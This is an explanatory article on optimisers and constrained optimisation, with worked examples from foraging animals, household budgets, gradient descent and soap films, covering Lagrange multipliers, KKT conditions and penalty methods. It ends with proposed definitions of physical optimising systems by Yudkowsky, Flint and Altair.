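# Optimisers: systems that pursue goals within constraints

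## What is an optimiser?

An optimiser is a system that tends to do whatever best achieves some goal within the constraints it faces. The word comes from optimisation, the mathematics of choosing the best of a set of alternatives. Fermat and Lagrange used calculus to find maxima and minima, and in the 1940s George Dantzig developed linear programming while working on training and supply schedules for the United States military. Biologists treat foraging animals as optimisers, and economists treat households and firms the same way, although nobody has set them a problem to solve. Computer scientists use the word for the procedures that train neural networks.

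### The parts of the definition

"System" is a loose word on purpose. It can mean an organism, a company, a running program or a soap film.

An optimiser's goal is a ranking of outcomes from worse to better. A ranking written as numbers is called an objective function. The economist Herbert Simon described the elements of a choice in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He observed that it is often enough to know that one outcome is better than another, without knowing by how much. He also distinguished options from outcomes. A chess player chooses among moves but ranks the positions they lead to, and may not know which position will follow. Finally, Simon separated the options open to a chooser from the smaller set the chooser actually considers.

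Constraints limit which options are available but don't change how those options rank. The options that satisfy every constraint make up the feasible set, and the "best" option is one that nothing else in that set outranks. It may still be a poor option, or serve a harmful goal. Without constraints, there is often no best option. For example, 2x has no largest value if x can be any number, but if x can be at most 5, the largest value is 10. The physicist William Bialek (2026) says in *Optimization principles, revisited* that anyone who claims organisms maximise some quantity must explain why that quantity cannot be arbitrarily large.

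The definition includes "tends to" because an option in mathematics is either optimal or not, while real systems make mistakes, stop early and are disrupted. Calling a system an optimiser means claiming that, across many situations, its behaviour stays near the best option and changes when the best option changes.

### A forager, a household and a program

Take a bird that feeds on scattered berry bushes. Each bush yields less per minute as the bird strips it, and flying to the next one takes time. In the standard model the goal is the highest long-run average rate of food intake. The options are the lengths of time the bird could stay at a bush, and the constraints are the travel time and the speed at which a bush runs out. The biologist Eric Charnov worked out the best choice, known as the marginal value theorem: leave when the current rate of gain has fallen to the average rate for the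 whole habitat, travel included. For identical patches, *How optimal foragers should respond to habitat changes* gives the rule as

F′(t*) = F(t*) / (T + t*)

where F(t) is the food gained after t minutes in a patch, F′ is the rate of gain at that moment, T is the travel time and t* is the best time to leave. Suppose a bush yields 10√t berries in t minutes and the next bush is four minutes away. The rule gives a stay of four minutes, which brings in 20 berries every eight minutes, or 2.5 a minute. Leaving after one minute would bring in 2 a minute, and staying for nine about 2.3. If the bushes were nine minutes apart, the best stay would be nine minutes.

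Real animals follow the rule loosely. *Reward maximization assessed using a sequential patch depletion task in a large sample of heterogeneous stock rats* describes an experiment in which rats could stay at a dwindling source of reward or switch to another after a delay. The rats stayed longer when the delay was longer, as the theorem predicts, but they stayed too long when it was short and left too early when it was long. They were optimisers that made errors, because their behaviour shifted in the right direction but not far enough.

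Pigeons can miss an option entirely. *Continuous foraging behavior shapes patch-leaving decisions in pigeons* (Hidalgo-Gadea, Güntürkün and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 30 peas hidden in each of two platforms, one on the ground and the other 75 centimetres up. Of the nine birds in the analysis, only four visited the raised platform after the first session, and six after the fourth. A bird that ignored it gave up half the food. Perhaps the flight was not worth the effort, or perhaps the bird never considered the platform as a place to feed, which the experimenters had worried about beforehand.

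A household has the same structure. In an exercise from *Doing the best you can*, a unit of CORE Econ's economics textbook, Zoë has £240 to spend on cinema tickets at £10 and nights out at £16. Her options are combinations of tickets and nights out. Her constraint is her budget, which leaves a feasible set of 202 whole-number combinations, from nothing up to 24 tickets or 15 nights out. Her goal is her own ranking of those combinations, which can't be worked out from the prices. If she wants plenty of both and scores each combination by multiplying the two numbers together, the best is 11 tickets and 8 nights out, for £238. If she can't stand the cinema, the best is 15 nights out, although the feasible set is the same.

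The third case is a short program from Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization*, an essay on which physical systems count as optimising. The program looks for the square root of two by reducing the error of a guess x, measured as (x² − 2)². It starts from a guess of 1, works out which direction lowers the error, moves the guess slightly that way and repeats. This method is called gradient descent, and it is also used to train neural networks, at a vastly larger scale. The first step takes the guess from 1 to 1.004, and after about 1,300 steps it settles at 1.41421. The goal is the lowest error, and the options are the values the guess can take. The main constraint is the computer's number format, which cannot represent the square root of two exactly, so the program can only come extremely close.

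Flint points out that the program will recover even if someone overwrites the guess halfway through, whereas most software would crash or return a wrong answer. He also writes that the first guess can be any number, which is an overstatement. From −1, the program settles at −1.41421, where the error is also zero. At exactly 0, the slope is flat, so the program stops immediately with an error of 4. From 100, each step overshoots by more than the last until the numbers overflow. A tendency holds from some starting points and survives some disturbances, so a claim that a system optimises is incomplete unless those starting points and disturbances are specified.

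### Problem, algorithm and system

People use the language of optimisation to describe a problem, a method of solving it or a thing in the world, often without saying which they mean.

An optimisation problem is a mathematical object and doesn't act. Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, in its section *Optimization*, defines one as a set of variables with their possible values, a function that scores every assignment of values, and a criterion, usually to minimise or maximise the score. A problem may have one answer, several or none, whether or not anybody looks for them.

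An algorithm is a procedure for finding an answer or getting close to one. In machine learning, "optimiser" usually means an algorithm. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (2025) defines an optimiser by the space it searches and the method it uses to search. One problem can have many algorithms. Zoë could write out all 202 combinations and compare them, or start with any one of them and keep swapping tickets for nights out as long as the swaps improve the combination.

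Other systems behave as if they were solving a problem, and some of them run no algorithm in any ordinary sense. The Steiner problem, for example, is to find the shortest network of lines joining a set of points, with extra junctions allowed. Computer scientists have written algorithms for it, but a soap film stretched across pins between two parallel plates also settles into a network of this kind, with three branches meeting at 120 degrees at each junction. Surface tension pulls the film towards a smaller area, without any step that lists the possible networks or compares their lengths.

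The definition at the start applies to systems, including the soap film, so it does not require consciousness or intention. Zoë has both, but Hidalgo-Gadea and colleagues note in their review of foraging rules that a slime mould, a single giant cell with no neurons, can also solve shortest-path problems. Flint's favourite example is a tree. With no part in charge, it keeps growing towards its full size after someone cuts off a branch, and may sprout a new trunk if someone cuts through the old one.

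The goal does not have to be written down anywhere either, though some researchers insist that it must be. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) reserves "optimizer" for a system that searches internally through possibilities and scores them against an objective represented inside it. This definition suits a study of what a neural network is computing, and it excludes the soap film and the tree. Usage has not settled. *Optimization*, a page by Dovetail, a group that studies the theory of agents, calls the whole system an "optimizing system" and keeps "optimizer" for a specific region of it that can be credited with the optimising.

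An optimiser also doesn't have to succeed. The rats collected less reward than they could have, and a chess player who loses every game to a stronger opponent may still be choosing moves in order to win.

### Local and global optima

Systems that improve by small steps are prone to getting stuck at a local optimum, an option that is at least as good as those close to it but may be worse than others in the feasible set. A global optimum is at least as good as every other option in that set.

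A soap film can settle into a shape that is not the shortest one available. When it connects four pins at the corners of a rectangle 4 centimetres by 3, the film can form two junctions joined by a bar. The network's total length is about 9.2 centimetres if the bar is parallel to the long sides, and about 9.9 if it is parallel to the short sides. Any slight shift makes either network longer. A film in the longer network would have to stretch before it could shrink into the shorter one, so it stays where it is. *Steiner trees and spanning trees in six-pin soap films* (2008) describes the stable film as being at a minimum of surface energy that may be local or absolute.

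A soap film doesn't always settle into the global optimum. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson tested this in *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality* (2005), after others had argued that soap bubbles solve the Steiner problem quickly and that a famous class of hard problems must therefore be easy. With three or four pegs, the film usually formed the shortest network. Sometimes it formed triangular bubbles, which no shortest network could contain. Aaronson saw no reason to believe that soap was doing anything computers can't.

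The distinction between local and global optima doesn't matter when the error function is shaped like a single bowl, because the only low point is the lowest one. Bialek also describes rough landscapes, familiar from the physics of disordered magnets, in which the number of local optima grows exponentially with the number of variables and small moves practically never reach the best one. Nobody knows which kind of landscape fits most living systems, but Bialek thinks the smooth one is at least possible.

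### Optimising and satisficing

A system can also stop short of the best option because it has found one that is good enough. Simon called this satisficing. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), he described a chooser who forms an aspiration for how good an option should be, searches, and takes the first one that meets it. The aspiration can rise when good options are plentiful and fall when they are scarce.

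In his 1955 example, a person selling a house regards $15,000 as acceptable. Suppose the offers are $14,500, $16,000 and $25,000, in that order. A satisficer takes the $16,000, while an optimiser who can choose among all three takes the $25,000. If the order is reversed, both take the $25,000. Only the satisficer's choice depends on the order, which gives a practical way to tell the two apart.

Simon anticipated the objection that any rational seller would prefer the higher price. He answered, in part, that offers often come one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. This makes the contrast less sharp, because an optimiser who counts the cost of waiting might also take the $16,000.

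The same behaviour can be described as satisficing or optimising. Simon wrote the satisficer's goal as a score of 1 for any satisfactory price and 0 for anything less. Prices of $16,000 and $25,000 both score 1, so a seller who accepts $16,000 has maximised the score and counts as an optimiser.

### Almost anything fits

The same trick works on nearly everything. In an extreme version from Hubinger and colleagues, a system scores 1 if it does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise, which makes a bottle cap perfectly optimal at behaving like a bottle cap. *Defining optimization*, an overview of the search for a formal definition, calls such goals trivial targets and notes that any sequence of choices maximises some utility function. The trick also works with ordinary goals. In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, Daniel Filan observes that his bank balance would be much lower without his liver,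 and that the liver could hardly do more to raise it, yet it seems wrong to say that the liver is optimising his bank balance.

We have just as much freedom in choosing the constraints when we describe something as an optimiser. If a brick can only lie still, then lying still is the best it can do for any goal. A soap film stuck in the longer network is a perfect optimiser if we count as feasible only the networks it can reach without stretching. If Zoë buys one cinema ticket and burns the other £230, we can say that she prefers that outcome to all others, or that she never considered the other 201 combinations. Either explanation, with its details changed, would fit just as well if she had bought fifteen nights out.

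Bialek's safeguard is to define what is best and what is possible precisely enough that measurements could prove the claim wrong. This is easier with a program than with an animal, because anyone can read the program's code. A rat that stays too long at a dwindling source of reward may be a mediocre maximiser of reward per minute. It may equally be an excellent maximiser of reward minus some unmeasured penalty for moving, and it would stay for the same time in either case.

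## What do constraints do in an optimisation problem?

Constrained optimisation is the mathematics of pursuing a goal within limits. It can be used to calculate how much a limit worsens the best achievable result, and to work out when a penalty can replace the limit.

Textbooks usually put an optimisation problem in a standard form:

maximise f(x)

subject to gᵢ(x) ≤ bᵢ for i = 1, …, m

and hⱼ(x) = cⱼ for j = 1, …, p

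Here x is an option, usually a list of numbers, and f is the objective function. Each g or h measures something about the option, such as its price or weight. An inequality constraint sets an upper limit on that measurement, and an equality constraint fixes its value. Minimising a quantity is the same as maximising its negative, so the same form covers both minimisation and maximisation.

### Why many problems need constraints

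Suppose a shopper has £100 to spend on rice at £1 a kilogram and lentils at £2 a kilogram. She scores a basket of x kilograms of rice and y kilograms of lentils as ln x + ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm. More of either food always raises the score, but each extra kilogram adds less than the one before. Going from 1 kilogram to 2 adds about 0.69, and so does going from 50 to 100. This score ranks baskets in the same order as the product xy.

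Without constraints, the shopper has no best basket, because doubling both quantities always adds about 1.39 to the score. Engineers face the same problem. In *Engineering Design Optimization*, Martins and Ning give the example of a program that minimises the weight of a structure with no lower bound on thickness. The program will choose negative thicknesses because they yield negative weight.

Some problems need no constraints, such as the search for the square root of two, where the program was minimising an error that can't go below zero. A badly chosen constraint can leave a problem without an answer. If the shopper must spend strictly less than £100, she can always spend another fraction of a penny, so no amount is best. If two limits contradict each other, she has no options at all. According to Rockafellar's *Basic Issues in Lagrangian Optimization*, when the functions are smooth and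 the limits include their boundary values (as "at most £100" does), a best option exists if at least one option is feasible and every variable has an upper and a lower bound. He regards a model that can't guarantee a solution as a faulty description of the problem.

### Lagrange multipliers and shadow prices

The shopper's budget is x + 2y ≤ 100. Another kilogram of rice adds about 1/x to her score and costs £1. Another kilogram of lentils adds about 1/y and costs £2, so a pound spent on lentils adds about 1/(2y). If a pound added more when spent on one food than on the other, she could raise her score by shifting money to that food. In the best basket the two gains are equal, so x = 2y. Spending the whole £100 then gives 50 kilograms of rice and 25 of lentils, with a score of 7.131.

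Lagrange's method reaches the same answer by a route that also works with many variables. It combines the objective and the constraint in one function, the Lagrangian:

L = ln x + ln y + λ(100 − x − 2y)

The new unknown, λ, is a Lagrange multiplier. Setting the slope of L to zero for each of the three unknowns gives

1/x = λ, 1/y = 2λ, x + 2y = 100

The first two equations give x = 1/λ and y = 1/(2λ). Putting these into the budget gives 2/λ = 100, so λ is 0.02, x is 50 and y is 25.

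The multiplier is the amount the last pound adds to the score, and economists call it the shadow price of income. If her income rises to £101, she buys 50.5 kilograms of rice and 25.25 of lentils, and her score rises by 0.0199. This is slightly less than the multiplier of 0.02 because each further pound adds a little less than the one before.

Now suppose the government rations rice to 40 kilograms a person. The shopper buys all 40 and spends the other £60 on 30 kilograms of lentils. Her score falls to 7.090. The Lagrangian gains a term for the ration, μ(40 − x), and the equations for the two goods become

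1/x = λ + μ, 1/y = 2λ

With x at 40 and y at 30, λ is 1/60, or about 0.0167, and μ is 1/40 − 1/60, or about 0.0083. An extra pound is worth less to her than before the ration, because she can only spend it on lentils. Dividing μ by λ gives the value of a looser ration in money. She would pay up to about 50p a kilogram, on top of the shop price, for permission to buy a little more rice.

A ration of 60 kilograms of rice doesn't affect a shopper who wants only 50. The constraint is slack, and its shadow price is zero. But whether a constraint is slack depends on the other constraints. Once her income passes £120, she wants more than 60 kilograms, and the ration binds.

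| Income | Rice ration | Rice bought | Lentils bought | Shadow price of £1 | Shadow price of 1 kg of ration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | none | 50 kg | 25 kg | 0.0200 | – |
| £100 | 40 kg | 40 kg | 30 kg | 0.0167 | 0.0083 |
| £100 | 60 kg | 50 kg | 25 kg | 0.0200 | 0 |
| £200 | none | 100 kg | 50 kg | 0.0100 | – |
| £200 | 60 kg | 60 kg | 70 kg | 0.0071 | 0.0095 |

No ration in the table makes her better off. A new constraint only removes options, so the best remaining option can't be better than the old best. If the old best is still allowed, it is still the best.

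Rosenberg, in *Extreme Abridgement of Boyd and Vandenberghe's Convex Optimization*, calls a constraint active when it holds with equality. Suppose a shopper has a ration of 50 kilograms of a good and would buy exactly that much without rationing. The ration is active because she uses all of it, but it does not bind because she would buy the same basket without it.

### The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions

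It isn't known in advance which inequality constraints will bind. Even a budget constraint might not bind, since a shopper who had enough of everything would keep some of her wealth. Osborne, in *Optimization with inequality constraints*, points out that there is no reason to insist that a consumer spend it all. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions cover every combination of binding and non-binding constraints. They describe an option x* together with a multiplier λᵢ for each inequality and νⱼ for each equality. The symbol ∇ denotes a function's gradient, the list of its slopes with respect to each variable.

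- Feasibility: gᵢ(x*) ≤ bᵢ and hⱼ(x*) = cⱼ. The option satisfies every constraint.
- Stationarity: ∇f(x*) = Σλᵢ∇gᵢ(x*) + Σνⱼ∇hⱼ(x*). The gain from any small change equals the value, at shadow prices, of whatever the change uses up.
- Sign: λᵢ ≥ 0. Loosening a ceiling never makes the best outcome worse.
- Complementary slackness: λᵢ(bᵢ − gᵢ(x*)) = 0. A limit with room to spare has a shadow price of zero.

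The conditions can be used to check a guess about which constraints bind. If the 60-kilogram ration is assumed to bind, the shopper buys 60 kilograms of rice and 20 of lentils, which makes λ equal to 0.025 and μ equal to −0.0083. A negative shadow price would mean that she gains from a tighter ration, so the guess is wrong. If the 40-kilogram ration is assumed to be slack, she buys 50 kilograms of rice, which exceeds the ration. Checking every case soon becomes impractical, because ten inequality constraints allow 1,024 combinations of binding and slack.

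William Karush derived the conditions in 1939, in an unpublished master's thesis at the University of Chicago. Kuhn and Tucker found them independently in *Nonlinear Programming* (1951) and interpreted the multipliers as prices for scarce commodities. *William Karush and the KKT Theorem* (Cottle, 2012) reproduces the letters the men exchanged after Kuhn saw the thesis mentioned in an economics book in 1974. Karush said that as a student he had never thought of publishing it, and that he later "felt rather diffident about that early work".

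The conditions can miss the best option if the feasible set has an awkward shape. In an example from Kuhn and Tucker, the task is to maximise x when y can be at most (1 − x)³ and neither can be negative. The feasible set narrows to a sharp point at x = 1, y = 0, which is the best option, but no multipliers satisfy the conditions there because the shadow price is infinite. Loosening the limit on y by 0.001 raises the best x by 0.1, and loosening it by 0.000001 raises it by 0.01, so the gain per unit grows without bound as the change shrinks. Kuhn and Tucker added an assumption, the constraint qualification, to exclude such cases.

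### Trading a budget for a penalty

A multiplier can also replace the constraint it came from. Imagine another shopper, with the same tastes and no budget, who loses 0.02 points for every pound she spends. She maximises

ln x + ln y − 0.02(x + 2y)

Setting the slopes to zero gives 1/x = 0.02 and 1/y = 0.04, so she also buys 50 kilograms of rice and 25 of lentils. A change in prices wouldn't tell the two shoppers apart either. If lentils rise to £4, both cut their lentils to 12.5 kilograms and leave their rice alone. (This is a peculiarity of the logarithmic score, which makes the budgeted shopper's multiplier depend on her income and not on prices.)

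If their income doubles, the budgeted shopper buys 100 kilograms of rice and 50 of lentils, but the penalised shopper buys the same amounts as before because her problem doesn't include income. Her penalty would have to fall to 0.01 per pound spent for her to match the budgeted shopper's purchases.

The £100 limit is no longer in her problem either. With a penalty of 0.018 she spends £111, and with 0.022 she spends £91. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, object to fixed penalties in training neural networks partly because the coefficient sets a trade-off rather than the required level. Finding a coefficient that produces the right level can take many attempts.

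One remedy is to raise the penalty when spending is over the limit and lower it when spending is under. Ramirez and colleagues use a method of this type, which they call the Lagrangian approach. Suppose the penalty changes by 0.0001 for each pound over or under the limit. When the limit doubles to £200, the penalised shopper is underspending by £100, so her penalty falls from 0.02 to 0.01 and she spends exactly £200.

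Another remedy is to penalise only the amount over the limit. With a penalty of 0.03 for each pound above £100, the shopper stops at £100, because the next pound of food would add slightly less than 0.02. With a penalty of 0.01, she would spend £200. *Penalty and Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, a textbook chapter, states the general rule that a penalty proportional to the violation can reproduce the constrained answer exactly, at least as a local optimum, once its coefficient exceeds the largest multiplier. Squaring the violation makes the function smoother, but the answer is no longer exact. If the shopper's penalty is half the square of her overspending in pounds, she overspends by about 2p.

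### When the exchange works

Kuhn and Tucker proved that constraints and multipliers are interchangeable when the functions have the right curvature and satisfy their constraint qualification. The objective has to be concave, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes above the graph. Each quantity under a ceiling has to be convex, meaning that such a line never passes below the graph. A linear cost, such as x + 2y, is both concave and convex. An option then solves the constrained problem exactly when there are multipliers such that the option maximises the Lagrangian at those multipliers and the multipliers minimise it at that option. When the functions have this curvature and are smooth, any option that satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions is a global optimum.

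A graph of the shopper's best score against her spending shows why concavity matters. If she spends £s, her best score is 2 ln s − ln 8. The curve has a slope of 0.02 at £100 and flattens as spending rises, so the straight line that touches it there lies above it everywhere else. A penalty of 0.02 a pound rises at the same rate as that line, so her score after the penalty is highest at £100. *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* bases its proof on the same picture, turned upside down for minimisation.

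If she instead scores baskets by multiplying x and y, the ranking is the same, and under a £100 budget she still buys 50 and 25. The multiplier on this scale is 25. But the best score is now s²/8, which curves upwards, so a penalty of 25 a pound no longer limits her spending. A tonne of each food scores 1,000,000 and incurs a penalty of only 75,000. Ten tonnes of each is better still, and no fixed penalty per pound would stop her buying more. Her choice under a budget therefore depends only on how she ranks baskets, but under a penalty it also depends on how that ranking is turned into numbers.

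Even with a concave objective, a penalty on spending can fail to determine what the shopper buys. If she valued only the total kilograms of food, whatever the kind, she would spend her £100 on rice, with a multiplier of 1. A penalty of 1 for each £1 spent would cancel the value of each kilogram of rice, so she would be equally happy with 100 kilograms, none or a million. The right basket would be only one of her best options. Making it the only one requires a strictly concave objective, such as the logarithmic score.

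In some constrained problems, no penalty coefficient gives the same answer as the constraint. Ramirez and colleagues minimise cos x for angles between 0 and 90 degrees, with a ceiling on sin x. If the ceiling is 0.5, the answer is 30 degrees. Replacing the ceiling with a penalty means minimising cos x + c sin x, which is always lowest at one end of the range. The minimum is at 90 degrees for any c below 1, which breaks the limit, and at 0 degrees for any c above 1, which obeys the limit but makes cos x larger than it needs to be.

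A penalty gives a correct answer to some constrained problem. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* describes multipliers as "fail-safe", because any solution they find is a true one, although they may not find one for every problem. For example, a shopper might choose the basket with the highest score after subtracting a penalty that rises with its price. No basket at the same price or less can have a higher score before the penalty, because it would also have a higher score after it, and she would have chosen it instead. She has therefore solved the budget problem for the amount she spent, though that may not be the intended budget.

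Rockafellar warns that, without convexity, the theory does not support economists' occasional hope that the right prices would let a society decentralise its decisions. He notes that convexity is missing in much of the real world, but allows an exception for markets with very many small agents, where the irregularities tend to average out.

### Where constraints come from

Constraints have different sources, although they are all treated alike mathematically. Some come from physical law. The shopper can't buy a negative weight of rice, and a bird can't fly between bushes instantly. Others come from limited resources, such as income, energy or hours in the day. The available options may also be limited, as when a shop sells rice only in whole sacks or doesn't stock lentils. People impose other constraints through rules, such as rations, safety standards and contracts. Researchers disagree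 about whether to treat limits on memory and calculation as constraints.

The source of a constraint matters because it determines who could relax it and how. Nobody can change a conservation law, but a shopper can earn more, a shop can order lentils and a government can end a ration. The shadow price indicates which of these changes would be worth making. Engineers use it to find which constraints most affect a design. Martins and Ning also advise them to reconsider any bound that the best design reaches, because designers sometimes set bounds tighter than the physics requires.

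A constraint is hard if no gain elsewhere can justify breaking it, and soft if it can be exceeded for a penalty. In *Constraints in linear optimization models*, a factory's normal working hours are a soft limit, which the factory can exceed by paying for overtime, up to a hard cap. The overtime rate has to be higher than the normal rate, or the model could schedule overtime while normal hours were still available.

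Rockafellar thinks modellers write down too many hard constraints. Someone who requires a total to stay below 5.6 might accept 5.9 if it brought large benefits elsewhere, and the 5.6 was partly guesswork. He describes a hard constraint as an infinite penalty. Ramirez and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake of turning a strict requirement into a penalty and then quietly lowering the coefficient. They recommend penalties for preferences and constraints for non-negotiable requirements. The positions are compatible, since both depend on finding out whether the person who set the limit would accept a trade.

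A rule written as a hard limit can act as a soft one in practice. Suppose the government enforces the 40-kilogram ration with a fine for each extra kilogram. At 40 kilograms, the shopper would pay up to 50p a kilogram above the shop price for a little more rice, so a fine of 60p keeps her at the ration, just as an unbreakable limit would. If the fine is 40p, she buys about 1.4 kilograms more and pays the fine.

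Which quantity is the goal and which is a constraint can also be a matter of choice. Rockafellar notes that a modeller who cares about several quantities picks one to optimise, somewhat arbitrarily, and holds the rest within limits. Instead of seeking the best basket within her budget, a shopper might look for the cheapest basket that is at least as good as 50 kilograms of rice and 25 of lentils. Her spending is then the goal, with the quality of the basket as a constraint. She would buy exactly those amounts of rice and lentils, for £100.

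### Changed constraints and the same goal

The shopper's basket changes from row to row of the table while her ranking stays the same. At least one constraint usually binds an optimiser's choice, so changing that constraint changes the choice. Prices, incomes, distances and rules change all the time, often while tastes stay much the same. So the goals of the rats that stayed longer when the delay was longer need not have changed.

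An explanation based on constraints is also easier to check than one based on tastes, because an observer can look up a price or time a delay without first watching the behaviour it is meant to explain. It also predicts which changes should have no effect. For a shopper with £100, cutting the rice ration from 60 kilograms to 55 should have no effect, but cutting it from 45 to 40 should have a large one.

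Still, a response to a constraint is weak evidence of optimising, since even shoppers who chose at random within their budgets would on average buy less of a food whose price had risen. A change in behaviour also doesn't prove that a constraint has changed. If the shopper came to care less about rice and scored baskets as 0.4 ln x + 0.6 ln y, she would buy 40 kilograms of rice and 30 of lentils, as she did under the ration. Giving her £200 to spend would show whether the ration or a change in tastes explained her choice. Under the ration she would buy 40 kilograms of rice and 80 of lentils, while with the new tastes she would buy 80 of rice and 60 of lentils.

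## When does a physical system count as optimising?

Anyone free to choose the goal and the constraints can describe almost anything as an optimiser. Researchers have tried to reduce that freedom by specifying which physical systems optimise. Some definitions depend only on outcomes, such as how unlikely a result was or how reliably the system reaches it. Others require a particular kind of internal machinery. Most of the proposals appeared on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss reasoning and AI, and none has won general acceptance. According to *Defining optimization*, people tend to feel that they know an optimiser when they see one. In the forum exchange *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?* (2026), one contributor calls the definition an open research question.

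### Counting improbable outcomes

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky measures optimisation by how small a target a process hits. The calculation needs a ranking of outcomes and a baseline, which gives the probability of each outcome if no optimiser is at work. If p is the baseline probability of doing at least as well as the process did, the score in bits is

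log₂(1/p)

Each extra bit halves the chance of doing as well without an optimiser.

Suppose someone tosses ten fair coins and lays them in a row, so that each of the 1,024 possible rows is equally likely. A player who wants the largest binary number, reading heads as 1 and tails as 0, may then turn coins over. A row scores log₂(1,024/n) bits, where n is the number of rows at least as good, including itself. Ten heads is the best row and scores 10 bits. The third-best row has a single tail, in the ninth place, and scores log₂(1,024/3), or about 8.4 bits. The worst row scores zero, because all 1,024 rows are at least as good.

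The score depends on the ranking. If the player only wants as many heads as possible, all ten rows with nine heads tie for second place. Eleven rows are then at least as good as the one that scored 8.4, so its score drops to about 6.5.

The score also depends on the baseline. If someone glues the first coin down heads up, half the rows become impossible. With a baseline that leaves them out, ten heads scores 9 bits instead of 10, because the glue accounts for the other bit. If the first coin is glued tails up, the player's best row is a tail followed by nine heads. That row scores just under 1 bit against all 1,024 rows, because 513 of them are at least as good, but 9 bits against the 512 rows she could produce. A player who does as well as her constraints allow can therefore look barely better than chance if the baseline ignores those constraints.

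The baseline need not treat all outcomes as equally likely either. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, a row of ten heads comes up about 35% of the time and scores only 1.5 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of proposed measures, uses a default distribution, which can represent what happens if the system doesn't act or takes some default action. The choice of default can greatly affect the score. For example, staying on the road through a bend scores higher if the driver's default is to let go of the wheel than if it is to brake and steer gently.

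An easy task can get a high score. In the discussion under *Measuring Optimization Power*, a reader compared two ways of filling ten million bits. In one task, all the bits must be identical. Only two strings qualify, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the other, the bits must encode a pleasant song. Far more strings qualify, so success scores less, although writing a song is surely harder than repeating a digit. Yudkowsky replied that producing identical bits would be harder for someone who tried strings at random and learned only whether each one passed. The task looks easy because people immediately see a short program that solves it.

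Other readers found that the score can be enormous or tiny for reasons unrelated to the optimiser. Someone looking for the shortest program that does a job could count only programs under one gigabyte, or all those under ten. Counting the larger set adds about 72 billion bits to the score, though the search may take no more work. An AI whose only goal is to stop a fair coin from landing heads can score only about 1 bit, even if it vaporises the coin and then searches the universe for evidence that the coin survived.

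Yudkowsky also treats a highly optimised outcome as strong evidence that an optimiser produced it. But as one of his readers pointed out, a 10-bit outcome, though unlikely by chance, is evidence against an optimiser if any optimiser present would have achieved at least 100 bits.

The ranking also needs a basis. If someone tosses a coin 30 times and then ranks the resulting sequence above all others, that sequence scores 30 bits. To prevent this, Yudkowsky requires that assuming a goal make the total description of events shorter, even after adding the words needed to state the goal. A goal that lists all 30 tosses doesn't make the description shorter. He also requires that there be no better description without a goal. A coin that always lands heads, for example, can be described better without one. It is useful to describe a system as optimising when people can disturb it enough to lose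 track of its next steps, yet can still predict where it will end up.

On this view, whether a system counts as optimising depends on the observer. A mind that could model a human brain as a set of moving parts would not need to mention the person's goals, although the person's behaviour would be the same.

Alex Altair's framework applies the same measure to systems that change over time. It ranks a system's possible states from lower to higher. As *Order-theoretic optimization* explains, the ranking has to be consistent, so if A ranks below B and B below C, then A ranks below C. Nothing inside the system has to prefer the higher states. Each state has its own Yudkowsky score, and the optimisation between two states is the final state's score minus the starting state's. If the coins start in the 512th-best row and end in the third-best, the score goes from 1 bit to 8.4, a gain of 7.4. The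 gain is zero if the state stays the same and negative if the system moves to a lower state.

Some systems move up the ordering by default. In *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023), Altair accounts for this by averaging the gain from many starting states over the same period and subtracting that average. If a machine were already turning tails over, and the average row would gain 5 bits without any help, a row that gained 7.4 bits would be credited with only 2.4.

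### Moving towards a target

*The ground of optimization* defines an "optimising system" without referring to improbability. Such a system tends to move from any state within a large set, called the basin of attraction, into a smaller set, called the target configuration set, even when something disturbs it. The system includes both whatever does the optimising and whatever it acts on. Flint imagines a team of builders sealed in a chamber with food, beds, materials and a blueprint. If someone sneaks in at night and removes a wall, the builders replace it the next day, so the chamber as a whole tends towards containing a finished house.

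The program that computes the square root of two counts as optimising. Its basin contains the states in which a working computer is running the code from a suitable first guess, and its target contains the states in which the memory holds the answer. The program recovers if someone overwrites the guess, but probably not if someone overwrites an instruction.

A ball in a valley qualifies too. It can start anywhere on the slopes, and a push only delays its arrival at the bottom, unless the push sends it over the ridge and out of the basin. The ball also has to stay round, since a cube would stop halfway down.

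By contrast, moving one ball on a busy billiard table changes where all of them come to rest, so Flint concludes that the table is not an optimising system. He says the same of a satellite, which simply follows a new orbit after a nudge. (Later in the essay he gives a satellite as an example of a system that settles into a stable loop, which is hard to square with this.)

His most developed example is a tree. The system is a sealed cube of soil and air, 100 metres on each side, with a single tree in it. The basin contains every state with a living tree or a viable seed, and the target contains every state with a tree as large as its biology and surroundings allow. The target includes a vast number of possible trees, with branches in different places, but they are a minute fraction of the ways the same atoms could be arranged. Cutting a branch changes which of those trees grows, but the system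 still tends to grow one.

One of the three respects in which Flint compares optimising systems is robustness, the range and size of the disturbances they survive. Adding a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom of the valley makes the system more robust, since the robot can lift the ball over a barrier that would have stopped it. It also adds weaknesses, since a single wrong bit in the robot's memory could leave the robot motionless. Flint therefore treats optimisation as a matter of degree, with the ball without the robot as a weak case.

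Duality is how cleanly the system divides into a part that optimises and a part that it acts on. A robot moving a vase divides easily into the robot and the vase, but a tree has no such clear division. Flint rejects the suggestion that the tree's DNA is the part that optimises, because a strand of DNA needs the cell's machinery and the rest of the tree to do anything, and damaging it in a few cells has little effect on the tree.

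A system is retargetable if a microscopic change can give it a different target while leaving it just as robust. Changing a few of a robot's memory cells can make it put a vase on a different shelf, but no change that small will make a ball roll to a different place. A tree is somewhere in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would mean editing the genes in all its cells at once.

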